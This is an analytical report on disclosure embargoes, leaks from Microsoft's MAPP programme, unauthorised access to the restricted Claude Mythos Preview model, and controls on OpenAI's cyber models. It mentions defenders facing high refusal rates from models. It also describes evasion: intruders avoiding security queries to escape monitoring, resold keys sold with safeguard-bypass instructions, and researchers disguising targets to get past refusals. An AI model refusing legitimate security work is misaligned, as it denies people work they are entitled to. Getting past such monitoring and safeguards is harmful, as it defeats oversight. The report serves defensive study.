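Some evidence supports Lorenc's claim. Amazon had found a proof of concept dating from about 02:00, and Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the release. But anyone could study the images, and they protected only people who used Chainguard's software and installed the new version. The CyberBinGym tests on compiled programs showed that attackers can do this kind of study quickly.

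In their notice, the PHP maintainers had also reserved the right to release earlier if details became public or evidence of exploitation appeared. So Lorenc could have taken his evidence to them and asked for an earlier release for everyone. Instead, he told the group only afterwards, which left them no chance to agree or to explain why the other distributors needed the remaining six hours.

Firewall rules pose a similar problem. *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship*, by Cloudflare's competitor Fastly, criticises an unnamed vendor for switching on a network-wide filter before the disclosure. Attackers can send test requests, see which ones the filter blocks and infer what the flaw is. That risk is real, but a filter also protects every website behind it without any action by the owners. Cloudflare's rules went live about three hours after Amazon's earliest proof of concept, so they could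 reveal much less than they would have a week earlier.

### What the leak cost

PHP's maintainers had kept the flaws out of public view for 70 of the planned 72 days, counting from Calif's first report. The leak did limited damage partly because it came so late that distributors already had the patches. If the post had appeared in August, PHP could have offered only partial protective settings while its developers rebuilt parts of the engine. The 2018 Meltdown and Spectre embargo, which Hackaday mentions as a parallel, also broke near its end, after about six months and six days before the planned date. Late leaks may be common, since organisers tell more people as the release approaches.

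When PHP announced the new time, the distributors had 18.5 hours left to prepare instead of 42.5. The Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, some of whom worked through weekends and around the clock. Much of that work went into the repair and would have been necessary even without a leak.

Website owners, meanwhile, knew that a critical flaw existed but could not yet fix it. CERT-EU, which protects the EU institutions' networks, advised those who could not patch immediately to consider disconnecting their applications from the internet. Government bodies and hospitals in Europe shut down websites, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis took its economic database, FRED, offline. In Britain, 32 government services went offline, largely as a precaution while staff installed the updates. Some of these services would presumably have gone offline for the update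 anyway, but for less time.

It is less clear whether anyone broke into a server because of the leak. Barron told Reuters that nobody had reported exploitation before the fix, and by 24 October the Foundation still knew of no successful attack. Amazon's and Cloudflare's figures are compatible with this because they count attempts, and Cloudflare's may include researchers testing whether sites were vulnerable. But Cloudflare sees only traffic to its own customers, and a decoy server records only the attackers who choose it. A careful intruder who attacked a few valuable servers could have gone undetected by both.

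The attempt on 17 October came three days before the public leak. Amazon did not know how the attacker, who used an anonymising network, had obtained the exploit. A recipient may have passed it on or had it stolen. The attacker may also have found the flaws independently, as Wiz did. If the exploit worked, the effective window lasted 67 days and ended with this attempt rather than the forum post.

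Attempts rose to tens of thousands within 45 minutes of the release and to millions by that night. Few seem to have succeeded at first. In *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, Hacktron found no convincing public evidence of exploitation at scale by 26 October, although one researcher had recorded successful attacks on his decoy servers. Hacktron attributes this partly to the work of adapting the exploit to each target. It gave five models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to a site running MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. Claude Mythos 5.1 took almost three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol took just over six hours. The three open models failed.

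More serious attacks followed. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that from 30 October attackers used the flaws against Check Point's security gateways, installing backdoors and in some cases destructive tools. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) adds that hackers with suspected links to China breached a network affiliated with the US government, and that more than half of the over 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched on 19 November. The Check Point attacks began nine days after the fix came out and would probably have happened even if PHP had released it on schedule, so they are better evidence of the patch gap than of harm from the leak.

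### A notice that people can repeat

Petecooper wanted other users to be ready for an important update. PHP could have prepared them by announcing the date and time of the release a few days ahead, as Drupal had done in May. Its notice of 20 October did roughly this, but only after the leak. For its next security release, on 19 November, PHP announced a half-hour slot in advance and withheld the technical details until then. It did say that the critical flaws affected only unusual setups. This was more than its guide recommends disclosing, but it gave most administrators a reason not to shut their sites down.

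## How the number of recipients raises the risk: Microsoft's early-warning programme

Microsoft has given security companies advance details of flaws in its products every month since 2008. Dozens of firms receive them. Between 2008 and 2025, Microsoft traced one leak to a recipient and investigated two more suspected leaks. This record allows a rough estimate of how the risk grows with the number of recipients, which a single case such as the PHP embargo can't provide.

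### What the partners receive

Microsoft (2008) announced the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) on 5 August 2008 at Black Hat, a security conference. Van Horenbeeck (2012), whose team managed the programme, explains that attackers and security companies had been racing to work out which flaws each monthly update fixed. The companies needed the details to write signatures, the patterns that antivirus programs and network filters use to recognise attacks. With advance notice, they could have signatures ready on the day of the patch, giving some protection to customers who wanted to test the patch before installing it.

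Partners receive a technical description of each flaw, instructions for recognising an attack and sometimes a proof of concept. They pay nothing, but they sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not release their signatures before the patch. Microsoft's current rules exclude companies that make or sell attack tools. The rules divide the partners into four tiers:

| Tier | Notice before the patch | Who belongs to it |
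|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours, general information only | Partners whose countries require them to report flaws |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Other new partners |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | Experienced partners that share data on attacks |
| Validate | Not stated | Invited partners that test Microsoft's guidance |

The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) reported that a small group of vetted companies could receive details up to two weeks ahead.

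### Remote Desktop, 2012

On 13 March 2012 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. Two days later it learned that code for crashing unpatched machines was public. Wee (2012) wrote in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* that the code appeared to match what Microsoft had sent to MAPP partners.

Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, said that Microsoft had written the leaked program in November 2011. He recognised example data in it that he had supplied through the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the software's makers (SANS Internet Storm Center, 2012). ZDI denied being the source of the leak (Dark Reading, *Microsoft Slams Windows Exploit Code Disclosure*). In May 2012, Microsoft removed the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech from MAPP for breaching its non-disclosure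 agreement (Wee, 2012, *MAPP Update*).

Microsoft's statement of March 2012 shows that this leak concerned Remote Desktop, the subject of bulletin MS12-020. Some later accounts say it concerned Exchange, Microsoft's mail server, perhaps through confusion with the events of 2021.

The code became public only after the patch was released, so the known damage was to owners who had not yet installed it. DPTech, or someone it told, could have used the details earlier without anyone noticing.

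### Exchange, 2021

A leak from Microsoft's early-warning programme, MAPP, cannot have started the 2021 attacks on Exchange, because they began before Microsoft told any MAPP partners about the flaws in late February. Schneier on Security's *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack* quotes the researcher Nick Weaver, who notes that two groups of defenders detected the attacker on 5 and 6 January. The security firm DEVCORE reported flaws to Microsoft on 5 January, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2021).

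The suspicion concerns a second, far larger wave of attacks. SecurityWeek cites a Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft sent proof-of-concept code to some partners on 23 February and that the second wave probably began on 28 February. Investigators found similarities between that code and some of the attackers' tools. Microsoft released its patches on 2 March, a week early.

TechCentral, carrying a Bloomberg report, dates the notice to about 18 February. It also reports that Microsoft's inquiry focused on at least two Chinese companies and that the attacks compromised more than 60,000 systems. Microsoft told the Journal it had seen "no indications" of a leak from inside the company (Gizmodo), but it has not publicly named a partner as the source.

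Weaver thought the attackers knew or guessed that a patch was coming. The resemblance between the tools is better evidence of a leak than the timing, but it is not conclusive, because Microsoft's code and the attackers' code could both have come from the same earlier research, just as Microsoft's Remote Desktop program had come from Auriemma's data. If a partner did leak the code, the effective window had already closed for the January attackers, and the leak let more attackers exploit the flaw.

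### SharePoint, 2025

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for sharing documents, which many organisations run on their own servers. At a hacking contest in Berlin in mid-May 2025, the Vietnamese researcher Dinh Ho Anh Khoa demonstrated an attack that combined two SharePoint flaws. Dustin Childs of ZDI told Reuters that Microsoft notified MAPP partners on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, as reported in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. The other dates below come from Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025), Tenable's *CVE-2025-53770 Frequently Asked Questions About Zero-Day SharePoint Vulnerability Exploitation* (2025) and Sophos' *SharePoint ‘ToolShell’ vulnerabilities being exploited in the wild* (2025).

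| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-May | Khoa demonstrates the attack |
| 24 June | MAPP notice, 14 days before the patch |
| 3 July | MAPP notice, 5 days before the patch |
| 7 July | MAPP notice, 1 day before the patch; earliest attempted attacks that Microsoft found |
| 8 July | Microsoft patches the two flaws |
| 14 July | The security firm Code White announces that it has reproduced the attack |
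| 17 July | Earliest attack that Sophos confirmed |
| 20–21 July | Microsoft releases stronger fixes |

The three notices match the lead times of MAPP's tiers at the time. If a company first notified on 7 July leaked the details, somebody would have had to receive them and build an attack in less than a day. If a partner did leak them, it was therefore more likely one notified earlier.

Childs considered a MAPP leak "the likeliest scenario". Experts who spoke to The Wire China also found it suspicious that several Chinese groups attacked at the same time, just before the patch. Microsoft named two state-backed groups, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, and a third, Storm-2603, which later used the flaws to spread ransomware.

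The timing is weaker evidence of a leak than it first appears. About 54 days passed between the contest and the patch, and some MAPP partners had the details for the last 14. An attacker who found the flaws independently and started attacking on a random day in that period would have had roughly a one in four chance of starting after the first notice. Three groups would be much less likely to start together by coincidence, but one group could have found the flaws and shared them with the others.

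Independent discovery was also quite feasible. Kaspersky found that the published exploit closely resembled one for a SharePoint flaw from 2020, so someone who knew the old flaw might have found the new one by looking at related code.

People outside MAPP also knew about the flaws, including the contest's organisers, one of which was Childs' employer. ProPublica reported that a Microsoft team based in China had maintained the affected version of SharePoint for years, but found no evidence that the team had any role in the attacks. Attackers could also have stolen the details from any of these people.

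A leak may be needed to explain the attempted attacks of 7 July, but not the later ones. The Wire China describes a massive campaign that began that day, the day before the patch, but Microsoft reports only attempted attacks on that date. KrebsOnSecurity's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero-Day* (2025) reports that the firm Eye Security first spotted large-scale attacks on 18 July. By then the patch had been public for ten days, and Kaspersky found that attackers could get around it by adding a single forward slash. Most of the more than 400 organisations breached could have been attacked this way even if no MAPP partner had leaked anything.

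If there was a leak, it left defenders exposed for about one day before the patch. The faulty patch left them exposed for another 12 days, until Microsoft released the stronger fixes.

Microsoft has not published a conclusion from the investigation. Its spokesperson David Cuddy declined to discuss the findings and said there were "multiple working theories on the cause", according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025).

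### Should Chinese firms stay in?

Microsoft nevertheless changed the programme. In August 2025 it confirmed that in July it had stopped sending proof-of-concept code to partners in countries that require them to report flaws to the state. Those partners would instead get a general written description at the same time as the patch. The current rules allow them to get that description six hours before the patch.

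The change affects Chinese firms because a 2021 law, as Claims Journal describes it, requires companies and researchers to report any flaw they identify to a Chinese ministry within 48 hours. A partner with 24 hours' notice could have met that deadline after the patch was public. If the law also covers flaws that a partner learns about from Microsoft, a partner with five days' or two weeks' notice would have had to report them before the patch.

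Chinese partners have other ties to the state. The Wire China counted 19 of them among roughly 100 MAPP partners. Twelve were registered as supporters of a flaw database run by the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service. Ten of those were in a class that must submit at least 20 flaws a year. Registration gives the companies a regular channel to an intelligence service and a reason to use it. It does not show that they passed on flaws they learned about from Microsoft, because they can meet the quota with their own discoveries.

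There are good arguments for keeping these firms in the programme. Their customers run Microsoft software and also need protection from criminals. Partners also send Microsoft information, including 430 reports of flaws and nearly 158 million signs of attacks in one six-month period, according to Net Services Group's *Microsoft Launches a New Recognition Program for MAPP Partners*. Those totals cover all partners, but TechCentral notes that Microsoft named two Chinese firms, Qihoo 360 and Tencent, among its top three contributors in 2019. Adam Kozy, a consultant on Chinese hacking, told The Wire China that having Chinese partners gives the US a better view of what China can do. Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos argued that Microsoft would lose intelligence if it expelled firms from rival countries.

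Dakota Cary of the security firm SentinelOne called the restriction a "fantastic change" because Chinese companies have to respond to their government's incentives. The restriction doesn't prove that one of them leaked the SharePoint flaws. Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich, thought Microsoft had probably felt pressure to act because China's hacking was getting so much attention.

The compromise preserves most of the exchange. Microsoft's partner list still named at least ten of the 19 Chinese firms in November 2026. These firms now get less time and less precise information, so their customers may have weaker protection on the day of the patch. A general description could still help someone search for the flaw with a capable AI model, but only for six hours, after which everyone can learn far more from the patch.

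### From one recipient to many

Suppose that each recipient has the same chance p of leaking a secret, and that none affects the others. One recipient keeps the secret with a probability of 1 − p, and all n recipients keep it with a probability of (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 50 recipients and 87% with 200. A leak can therefore be likely even when each recipient seems very safe.

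The longer a recipient holds the secret, the more chances it has to leak. If p is the chance per year and the sharing lasts t years, the formula becomes:

1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

The exponent counts firm-years, so 50 firms for six months and 25 firms for a year carry the same risk.

If all three MAPP cases count as leaks, p is roughly 3 ÷ 1,700, or about 0.0018 per firm-year, based on 100 firms over 17 years. At that rate, the chance of a leak is about 4% for 50 firms over six months and 30% for 200 firms over a year.

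The figure of 100 firms is somewhat too high for the whole period. The Wire China's count is from 2025, whereas TechCentral gave 81 participants in 2021. With an average of 80, the rate rises to 0.0022 and the two results to about 5% and 36%. The number of leaks matters more:

| Leaks counted, 2008–2025 | Rate per firm-year | 50 firms, six months | 200 firms, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (only the proven case of 2012) | 0.0006 | 1% | 11% |
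| 3 (all known or suspected cases) | 0.0018 | 4% | 30% |
| 6 (as many again undetected) | 0.0035 | 8% | 51% |

If attackers found the SharePoint and Exchange flaws independently, the true rate is closer to the one in the top row. But investigators noticed the 2012 leak because somebody published the code, and they suspected the others because mass attacks followed. If a partner quietly gave one flaw to a spy agency that used it against a few targets, the leak would probably never be counted. The six in the last row is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many leaks went undetected.

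Even if the count of three is exactly right, so few events leave the rate uncertain. The usual 95% range runs from about a fifth of the estimated rate to three times it. For 200 firms over a year, that puts the chance of at least one leak between 7% and 64%.

### Where recipients differ from the formula

Recipients don't all have the same p. The chance that all of them keep the secret is the product of their individual chances of keeping it, and a few risky members can account for most of the danger. Suppose that all three MAPP leaks came from Chinese partners, and that the programme had about 15 such partners on average. Their leak rate would be 3 leaks ÷ 255 firm-years, or about 0.012 per firm-year, almost seven times the overall rate.

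The other partners are not necessarily safe. They would have had no known leaks in about 1,450 firm-years, but by a standard rule of thumb this is still compatible with a rate of up to 0.0021 leaks per firm-year, slightly above the average for the whole programme. Investigators have also looked hardest at Chinese firms, so they may have missed leaks elsewhere.

Laws are one reason for such differences. A firm under a reporting duty may have to pass on a finding even if its employees are honest and its computers are secure. Restricting what that firm receives lowers the risk more than vetting its staff would. Glasswing's members came from more than 15 countries, and a reporting duty in any of them could affect a finding shared with all members.

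The formula also assumes that leaks are independent, but two recipients that use the same contractor can both leak through it. If that is the only way they can leak, and the contractor has a 1% chance of a break-in, the chance of a leak is 1%, lower than the formula's answer of about 2%. But a single break-in would expose both recipients' secrets, and a count of recipients leaves out the contractor.

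A recent attack shows how one supplier can give attackers access to many organisations. In October 2026, Chinese state-aligned hackers compromised the backup service of ConnectWise, an IT services company on Microsoft's list of MAPP partners. *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026) reports that Microsoft found the group had tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems, mostly without success. There is no public evidence that the attackers took MAPP data, but a partner can become the source of a leak without breaking its agreement.

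The largest problem in applying the MAPP rate to AI programmes may be that their partners hold the secrets for much longer. With 24 hours' notice, a MAPP partner has unpatched flaws for only about 12 days a year, while a Glasswing member has the model every day. The risk may depend on the days of access, because an intruder who breaks into a partner on a random day is more likely to find something to steal if the partner always holds secrets. In that case, the three MAPP leaks imply a rate of about 0.054 leaks per partner per full year of access, and the risk for 50 firms over six months rises from 4% to 74%. If the risk instead depends on how often Microsoft sends out secrets, as it might when a careless employee forwards a notice within a minute, the original estimate is closer.

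### Counting people instead of firms

It might be better to count the people with access rather than the companies, because leaks come from individuals. If each person has a chance q of leaking per year, a firm with m people who have access has a yearly chance p = 1 − (1 − q)^m of a leak, which is roughly m × q when q is small. A bank that lets 500 employees read the findings would then be about 20 times as risky as one that allows 25.

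The physicist David Robert Grimes estimated q in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), a paper about how long large conspiracies could stay secret. He used three that had been exposed:

| Secret | People, by his estimate | Years until exposure |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | about 6 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | about 25 |
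| Flawed forensic work at the FBI | 500 | about 6 |

Estimated leak rates ranged from about 4 to 245 per million people per year. Grimes used the lowest, which makes secrets look easier to keep. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure, but only about 125 could keep one for a century at the same risk.

Critics object that the number of people who knew each secret is mostly guesswork. The figure of 30,000 for PRISM is roughly the agency's entire staff, most of whom presumably knew nothing about the programme. If only 1,000 knew, the rate per person would be 30 times as high. The choice of cases, by contrast, inflates the estimate, because all three secrets came out and the sample includes none that were kept.

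Grimes's formula also has a mathematical problem when it accounts for conspirators dying. It multiplies the time since the conspiracy began by a leak rate based on the people still alive, so the calculated chance that the secret has ever come out can fall as people die, which is impossible.

A conspiracy is also a poor model for a defender-only release. The leaks Grimes considers expose a secret to the public, often because somebody objects to the secret activity. An employee who sells a flaw wants it kept secret from everyone except the buyer. Leaks can also be accidental, as when Calif mistakenly posted a video of its attack on PHP.

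Grimes' range is still useful because it shows how imprecise these estimates are. If Glasswing's members filled all their seats, about 5,000 people could have access, and the chance of a leak over six months would be 1% at his lowest rate and 46% at his highest. Based on the MAPP record, the chance would be 36% if about ten people at each partner read the notices, which is a guess.

### How large should the pool be?

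Glasswing had about 50 members from 7 April to 2 June and about 200 from then until 6 October, assuming all the new members joined immediately. This gives about 8 firm-years of access before the expansion and 69 after it. At the MAPP rate of 0.0018 leaks per firm-year, the chance of a leak was about 1% in the first period and 13% over the whole programme. Outsiders gained access to the model in April, when the estimated chance was still very low. One early incident could be bad luck, but it is also what we would expect if the leak rate for continuous access is much higher than MAPP's.

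A short release window can offset a large number of recipients. Google's Fairwind has more than 650 partners, but the defender-only release of Gemini 4 Carbon lasted 13 days. That is 23 firm-years of exposure, with a leak risk of about 4%, nearly the same as for 50 firms over six months. If all 650 partners held a secret indefinitely, the same leak rate would give it an even chance of leaking within about seven months. OpenAI's Daybreak is harder to include in the calculation because it admits individuals as well as organisations, and a rate per firm is a poor guide to the risk from someone working alone.

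Developers accept the added risk because more recipients can fix more flaws. The size of that risk depends on what the recipients share. If each Glasswing member knows only the findings in its own software, a leak by one member exposes only that member's findings. At the early average of about 200 serious flaws per partner, a leak rate of 0.0018 would expose an average of 0.4 flaws per member per year. Each new member then adds very little risk.

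Leaked access to the model is more serious. At the MAPP rate, expanding the pool from 50 members to 200 raises the chance of a leak over six months from 4% to 16%. On the earlier crude estimate that an intruder finds 20 flaws, the expansion gives attackers an average of 2.4 more flaws. The 150 additional members would find 30,000 if they found flaws at the same rate as the first 50. If they fixed only one in ten before the window closed, they would still fix 3,000. That share is close to the 12% of Anthropic's own open-source reports that maintainers had fixed by November. Because the expansion adds 12 percentage points to the chance of a leak, a leak would have to give attackers about 25,000 flaws to cancel that benefit.

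By this calculation the larger pool is much better, and it would still be better if the leak rate were ten times as high. But counting flaws overstates its advantage, because an intruder picks flaws to use in attacks, whereas most of the 3,000 might never have been used. The most important software companies also tend to join first, so later members probably fix flaws in software that fewer people depend on. A hospital network that joins late may still be worth including because nobody else can repair its internal systems.

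The argument for a large pool of recipients is weakest when every recipient gets every finding. MAPP works roughly this way within each tier, and a notice can now cover far more flaws than it did in 2012. Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) counted 621 new Microsoft CVEs that month, including some in online services that require no action from users. Microsoft (2026) reported in May that AI was finding more flaws in code its engineers had studied closely.

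Each partner can use only some of the flaw details that Microsoft shares. The security company Zscaler (2026) released protections for 26 of July's flaws. Van Horenbeeck explains that network filters are often poor at recognising attacks hidden in Office documents, while antivirus programs are often poor at stopping attacks that arrive over the network. If Microsoft sent each company only the flaws that its products can detect, a leak would expose fewer flaws and customers would lose little protection.

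## Outsiders using a restricted model: Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

An outsider who can use a restricted model can ask it to find new flaws, whereas a MAPP partner that leaks a notice reveals only the flaws described in it. A small online group reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model and Project Glasswing. The group apparently still had access when the story came out two weeks later.

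### One source and a live demonstration

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) relied on one anonymous person and documents its reporters had seen. The group used a private chat channel on Discord where members look for information about unreleased AI models. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

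One member of the group already had some access through a job at an Anthropic contractor. The group then guessed where Anthropic had put the new model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the guess drew on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group may have been waiting for the launch, because Fortune had already revealed the model's existence after finding details in a publicly accessible database.

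Accounts differ on what the contractor's employee did. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says that the group used the credentials of the employee, who was a member, while Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says that the employee gave colleagues access to the model. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reproduces a Bloomberg passage in which the employee appears to be the person who spoke to Bloomberg. If so, most of what the public knows about the group comes from a participant who feared reprisals and had good reason to make the episode sound harmless.

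| Statement | Who or what supports it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment | Anthropic |
| There was no evidence that the access went beyond that environment or affected Anthropic's own systems | Anthropic |
| The group could use Mythos Preview | Screenshots and a live demonstration |
| The access began on 7 April, and the group used the model regularly | Bloomberg's source |
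| The group did no security work with the model | Bloomberg's source |
| The group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models | Bloomberg's source |

Anthropic confirmed the investigation but did not say outright that the group had gained access, though the demonstration makes the access hard to doubt. The last two statements in the table are much less certain. Anthropic could presumably check both against its records, but it does not seem to have published its findings.

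### At least fourteen days

The access lasted at least two weeks, from 7 to 21 April. No public account seems to give the date it ended.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic noticed the group before Bloomberg asked about it. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", and the group reportedly still had access when the article appeared, which suggests that Anthropic first learned of the access because the group talked to a journalist. Anthropic might have known earlier and left the access open to watch the group, but there is no public evidence for that.

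The group reportedly used Mythos Preview for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Tom's Hardware reports that the members avoided security questions so that Anthropic would not detect them and revoke their access. This is plausible, since a monitoring system that looks for requests to write exploits would not flag a request to build a web page.

An attacker could have used the same two weeks to build working exploits, and the Firefox and Windows tests suggest that this is ample time. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700. Somebody at the supplier might have questioned a bill that size, but perhaps only after the attacker had the exploits.

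If the source told the truth, the group had the capability but obtained no findings, and defenders lost nothing. If one member was quietly searching for flaws, the period when only defenders had the capability effectively ended the day it began. Fable 5, the first public model of the same class, came out about nine weeks later with safeguards that this member would not have faced in the same form.

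David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, was not surprised. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the chosen companies probably had access, and that every person added made a leak more likely. He also concluded that China must already have got in if a "random Discord online forum" could, which goes further than the evidence. The incident shows that hobbyists with one useful contact could reach the model. A state intelligence service probably could have done so too, and would not have revealed its access to a journalist, but Lindner offered no evidence that one did.

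### Using a model and stealing it

The group used a copy of Mythos Preview running on computers that Anthropic or its suppliers controlled. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model on other machines. The developer can't switch off the stolen copy or see what the thief asks it, and the thief can retrain it to stop refusing requests. There is no sign that anyone stole the weights of Mythos Preview in April.

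Access through a supplier is a smaller loss than stolen weights because the developer can withdraw the access and the requests pass through systems that can record them. If the records show that an intruder found flaws in five programs, the developer can warn their makers and ask them to fix the flaws quickly. If the weights were stolen, there would be no such records, and nobody would know which makers to warn.

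The records are less useful when an intruder and a real employee use the same account. An investigator then has to work out who wrote each request, perhaps from the time of day or the address it came from. Some customers also have a zero data retention agreement, under which the developer does not keep their requests or the model's answers. They may want this because they show the model private source code, but it also removes evidence an investigator would need.

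Closing an intruder's account doesn't take back the exploits and findings they have already copied. Suppose an intruder finds a flaw on day 10, the developer closes the account on day 14, and a hospital installs the fix on day 60. The hospital is exposed for 50 days, 46 of them after the account is closed. If the developer had closed the account on day 9, the intruder would have left without this flaw. Noticing an intruder a few days earlier can therefore prevent weeks of exposure.

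Suppliers make it harder to notice outsiders using a restricted model. AI developers give outside firms access to their models for work such as testing and rating answers, and each firm manages its own staff and computers. The Next Web attributes the incident to the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the controls at a supplier with access. Such a supplier may never appear on a list of Glasswing members, although its employees are also part of the recipient pool.

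### The market for AI accounts

The Discord group appears to have shared its access out of curiosity. Other people sell access to AI models for money.

Sellers can steal accounts or open new ones under false names. They can steal an account by tricking its owner into revealing a password or by finding an API key, the code a program uses in place of a password. Programmers sometimes leave these keys in public code by accident. The owner of a stolen account may notice a strange bill and cancel the account. An account opened under a false name has no other owner to notice misuse, so the developer has to detect it.

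In early 2026 the security firm Pillar Security reported about 35,000 attack sessions against decoy AI servers, and linked part of this activity to a marketplace that resold access to models. Attackers are therefore searching for unprotected AI systems often, and largely with automated tools. The figure doesn't measure thefts or sales, because each session was an attempt on a decoy and one attacker can produce thousands of them. Much of the trade in access also has nothing to do with hacking, since a buyer may only want to use an expensive model at someone else's expense.

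An earlier case is closer to the problem of restricted models. Microsoft took legal action, made public in January 2025, against a group that had used keys stolen from customers of its AI service. The group resold the access with instructions for bypassing the safeguards, and buyers used it to make harmful images. They were paying for output they could not get through an ordinary account.

An account for a restricted cyber model would have the same attraction. GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost none of the advanced requests that GPT-5.6-Cyber could handle, so no number of ordinary accounts would replace one with access to the cyber model. No sale of such an account seems to have become public. The general trade is weak evidence that secret sales are happening, because restricted accounts are few and their owners have passed checks that ordinary customers don't face. A seller would also have to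 advertise where the developer's investigators could see it, unless they sold privately to one trusted buyer, which would be much harder to discover.

### What each control stops

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as one for finding and confirming exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. Its conditions of use are stricter than those for most AI models and cover several ways of gaining access.

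| Control | What it stops | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Signing up under a false name | An approved person lends or sells access |
| Physical security key | Signing in with a stolen password | Malware takes over a computer after its owner has signed in |
| List of approved networks | Using a stolen API key from elsewhere | An intruder works from inside an approved network |
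| Access only for chosen staff and projects | Reaching the model through any account at an approved company | Somebody steals one of the chosen accounts |
| Monitoring | Obvious misuse by someone who has signed in correctly | Misuse that resembles normal security work |
| Limits on users and spending | Large-scale use of one account | A few valuable exploits |

Identity checks mainly help prevent false sign-ups. OpenAI checks the identity of individuals who apply for Daybreak Blue. For large customers, it may verify the organisation instead of each person, according to its troubleshooting page. OpenAI then relies on the customer to hire trustworthy employees and contractors and to supervise them.

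Since 1 October, individuals have also needed at least one physical security key to keep their Daybreak access. At login, the website sends the key a random challenge, and the key computes a response using a secret that never leaves it. The response is valid only for the website's real address, so a criminal who runs a convincing copy of the login page can't use it to log in to the real site. OpenAI switches off passwords and text-message codes on these accounts. It does not accept a software passkey, a login secret stored on a phone or computer, as the required key. Many passkeys are copied automatically between a person's devices, which gives a thief more places to steal them from. Organisations with Daybreak Red follow separate security rules.

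A physical key protects a person's login, but programs sign in with API keys, which are easy to copy. According to OpenAI, an API key works with GPT-6 Cyber only if OpenAI has approved the organisation for that model, the organisation has switched on Daybreak Red for the project, and the request comes from a network address on the organisation's approved list. The list stops a thief who copies a key from an engineer's laptop and tries to use it at home, but not one who controls the laptop while it is in the office.

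Daybreak is off by default even after approval. The organisation has to switch it on for particular staff or projects, so stealing a random employee's login usually isn't enough to get access. If an administrator switches it on for everybody, the organisation loses most of this protection.

Monitoring is hardest because a penetration tester and a thief may type the same request. The developer has to look for other signs, such as a sudden change in an account's level of activity or a target that the account holder has no right to test. Intruders can disguise the target, as Hacktron's researchers did to get past Opus 5's refusals. The Vanguard USA reports that GPT-6 Cyber checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. That might catch an intruder earlier if the check uses information about the target that the intruder can't fake.

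Usage limits are meant to reduce how much an intruder can get from the model after gaining access. With a spending limit of $1,000 a week, producing the eight Windows exploits would have taken almost four months. The same limit would also have slowed a legitimate security team testing its own software.

Several of these controls could have hindered the Discord group, though how much depends on details that neither Anthropic nor Bloomberg has published. An identity check would have done little, since the contractor's employee would presumably have passed it. A physical key would have stopped outsiders who had only a copied password, but not a colleague who used the employee's computer or whom the employee deliberately let in. The most direct remedy would have been to check on every request whether the account had permission to use the model, so that guessing the model's location would not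 have been enough to gain access.

OpenAI's ban on passing on access has one large exception. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike may build the models into security products and services. This brings the models to organisations that could never run them well on their own, but it also gives attackers a reason to steal the logins of each company's clients. The danger is small if the product only lists flaws in the client's own systems, and much greater if clients can write requests freely and choose what to examine.

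### The cost to defenders

The same controls take time and money from the people they are meant to help. In August, Axios reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, also reports a complaint that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave researchers worse off than attackers, who can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

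OpenAI's own figures support part of this complaint, since Blue access barely raised the share of advanced requests that GPT-5.6 Sol completed. Red would solve the problem, but OpenAI doesn't accept individual applications for it, so an independent researcher who maintains an important library in their spare time normally can't get it. Madhavapeddy was in much the same position with cohttp when Fable refused to help him and DeepSeek's model did.

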